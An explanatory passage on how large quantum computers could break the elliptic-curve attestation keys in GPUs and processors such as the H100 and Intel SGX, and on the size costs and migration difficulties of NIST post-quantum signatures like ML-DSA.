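A sufficiently large quantum computer could compromise every elliptic-curve identity without anyone stealing a key, because it could calculate each private key from the public key in its certificate. An attacker could then impersonate any registered GPU without touching it. No publicly known quantum computer is large enough, but anyone issuing long-lived certificates has to allow for one. The H100 uses 384-bit elliptic-curve keys, and Intel's SGX root certificate, with a 256-bit key, is valid until the end of 2049.

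Post-quantum signatures rely on mathematical problems that quantum computers aren't known to solve efficiently. In 2024, the US standards agency NIST published standards for two such schemes, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. Both need more space than conventional signatures. At ML-DSA's highest security level, a public key takes 2,592 bytes and a signature 4,627, so a chain of five certificates needs about 36 kilobytes for its keys and signatures. The H100's chain needs about one kilobyte for them.

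New chips can have both an elliptic-curve identity and a post-quantum one. Version 2 of Caliptra, for example, supports ML-DSA keys alongside elliptic-curve keys. Intel (2026) lists "Post-Quantum Ready Microcode Authentication" among its security features, but this protects the processor's microcode updates and doesn't replace the elliptic-curve keys in its attestation certificates.

Moving an existing chip to a new algorithm is much harder. If its fuses hold the elliptic-curve private key, a quantum attacker can calculate that key and then any other key derived only from it. If they hold a separate seed, the attacker can't work back from the private key to the seed, so new firmware could safely derive an ML-DSA key from the seed. But in a DICE design, changeable firmware can't reach the seed and has only a secret that depends on its own hash, so the ML-DSA key would change with some updates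 and need a new certificate each time. NVIDIA hasn't said which case applies to the H100.

A chip can use its elliptic-curve key to prove that a new ML-DSA key belongs to it, but only until quantum computers can forge that proof. After that, someone would have to visit each chip and collect its new key by hand.
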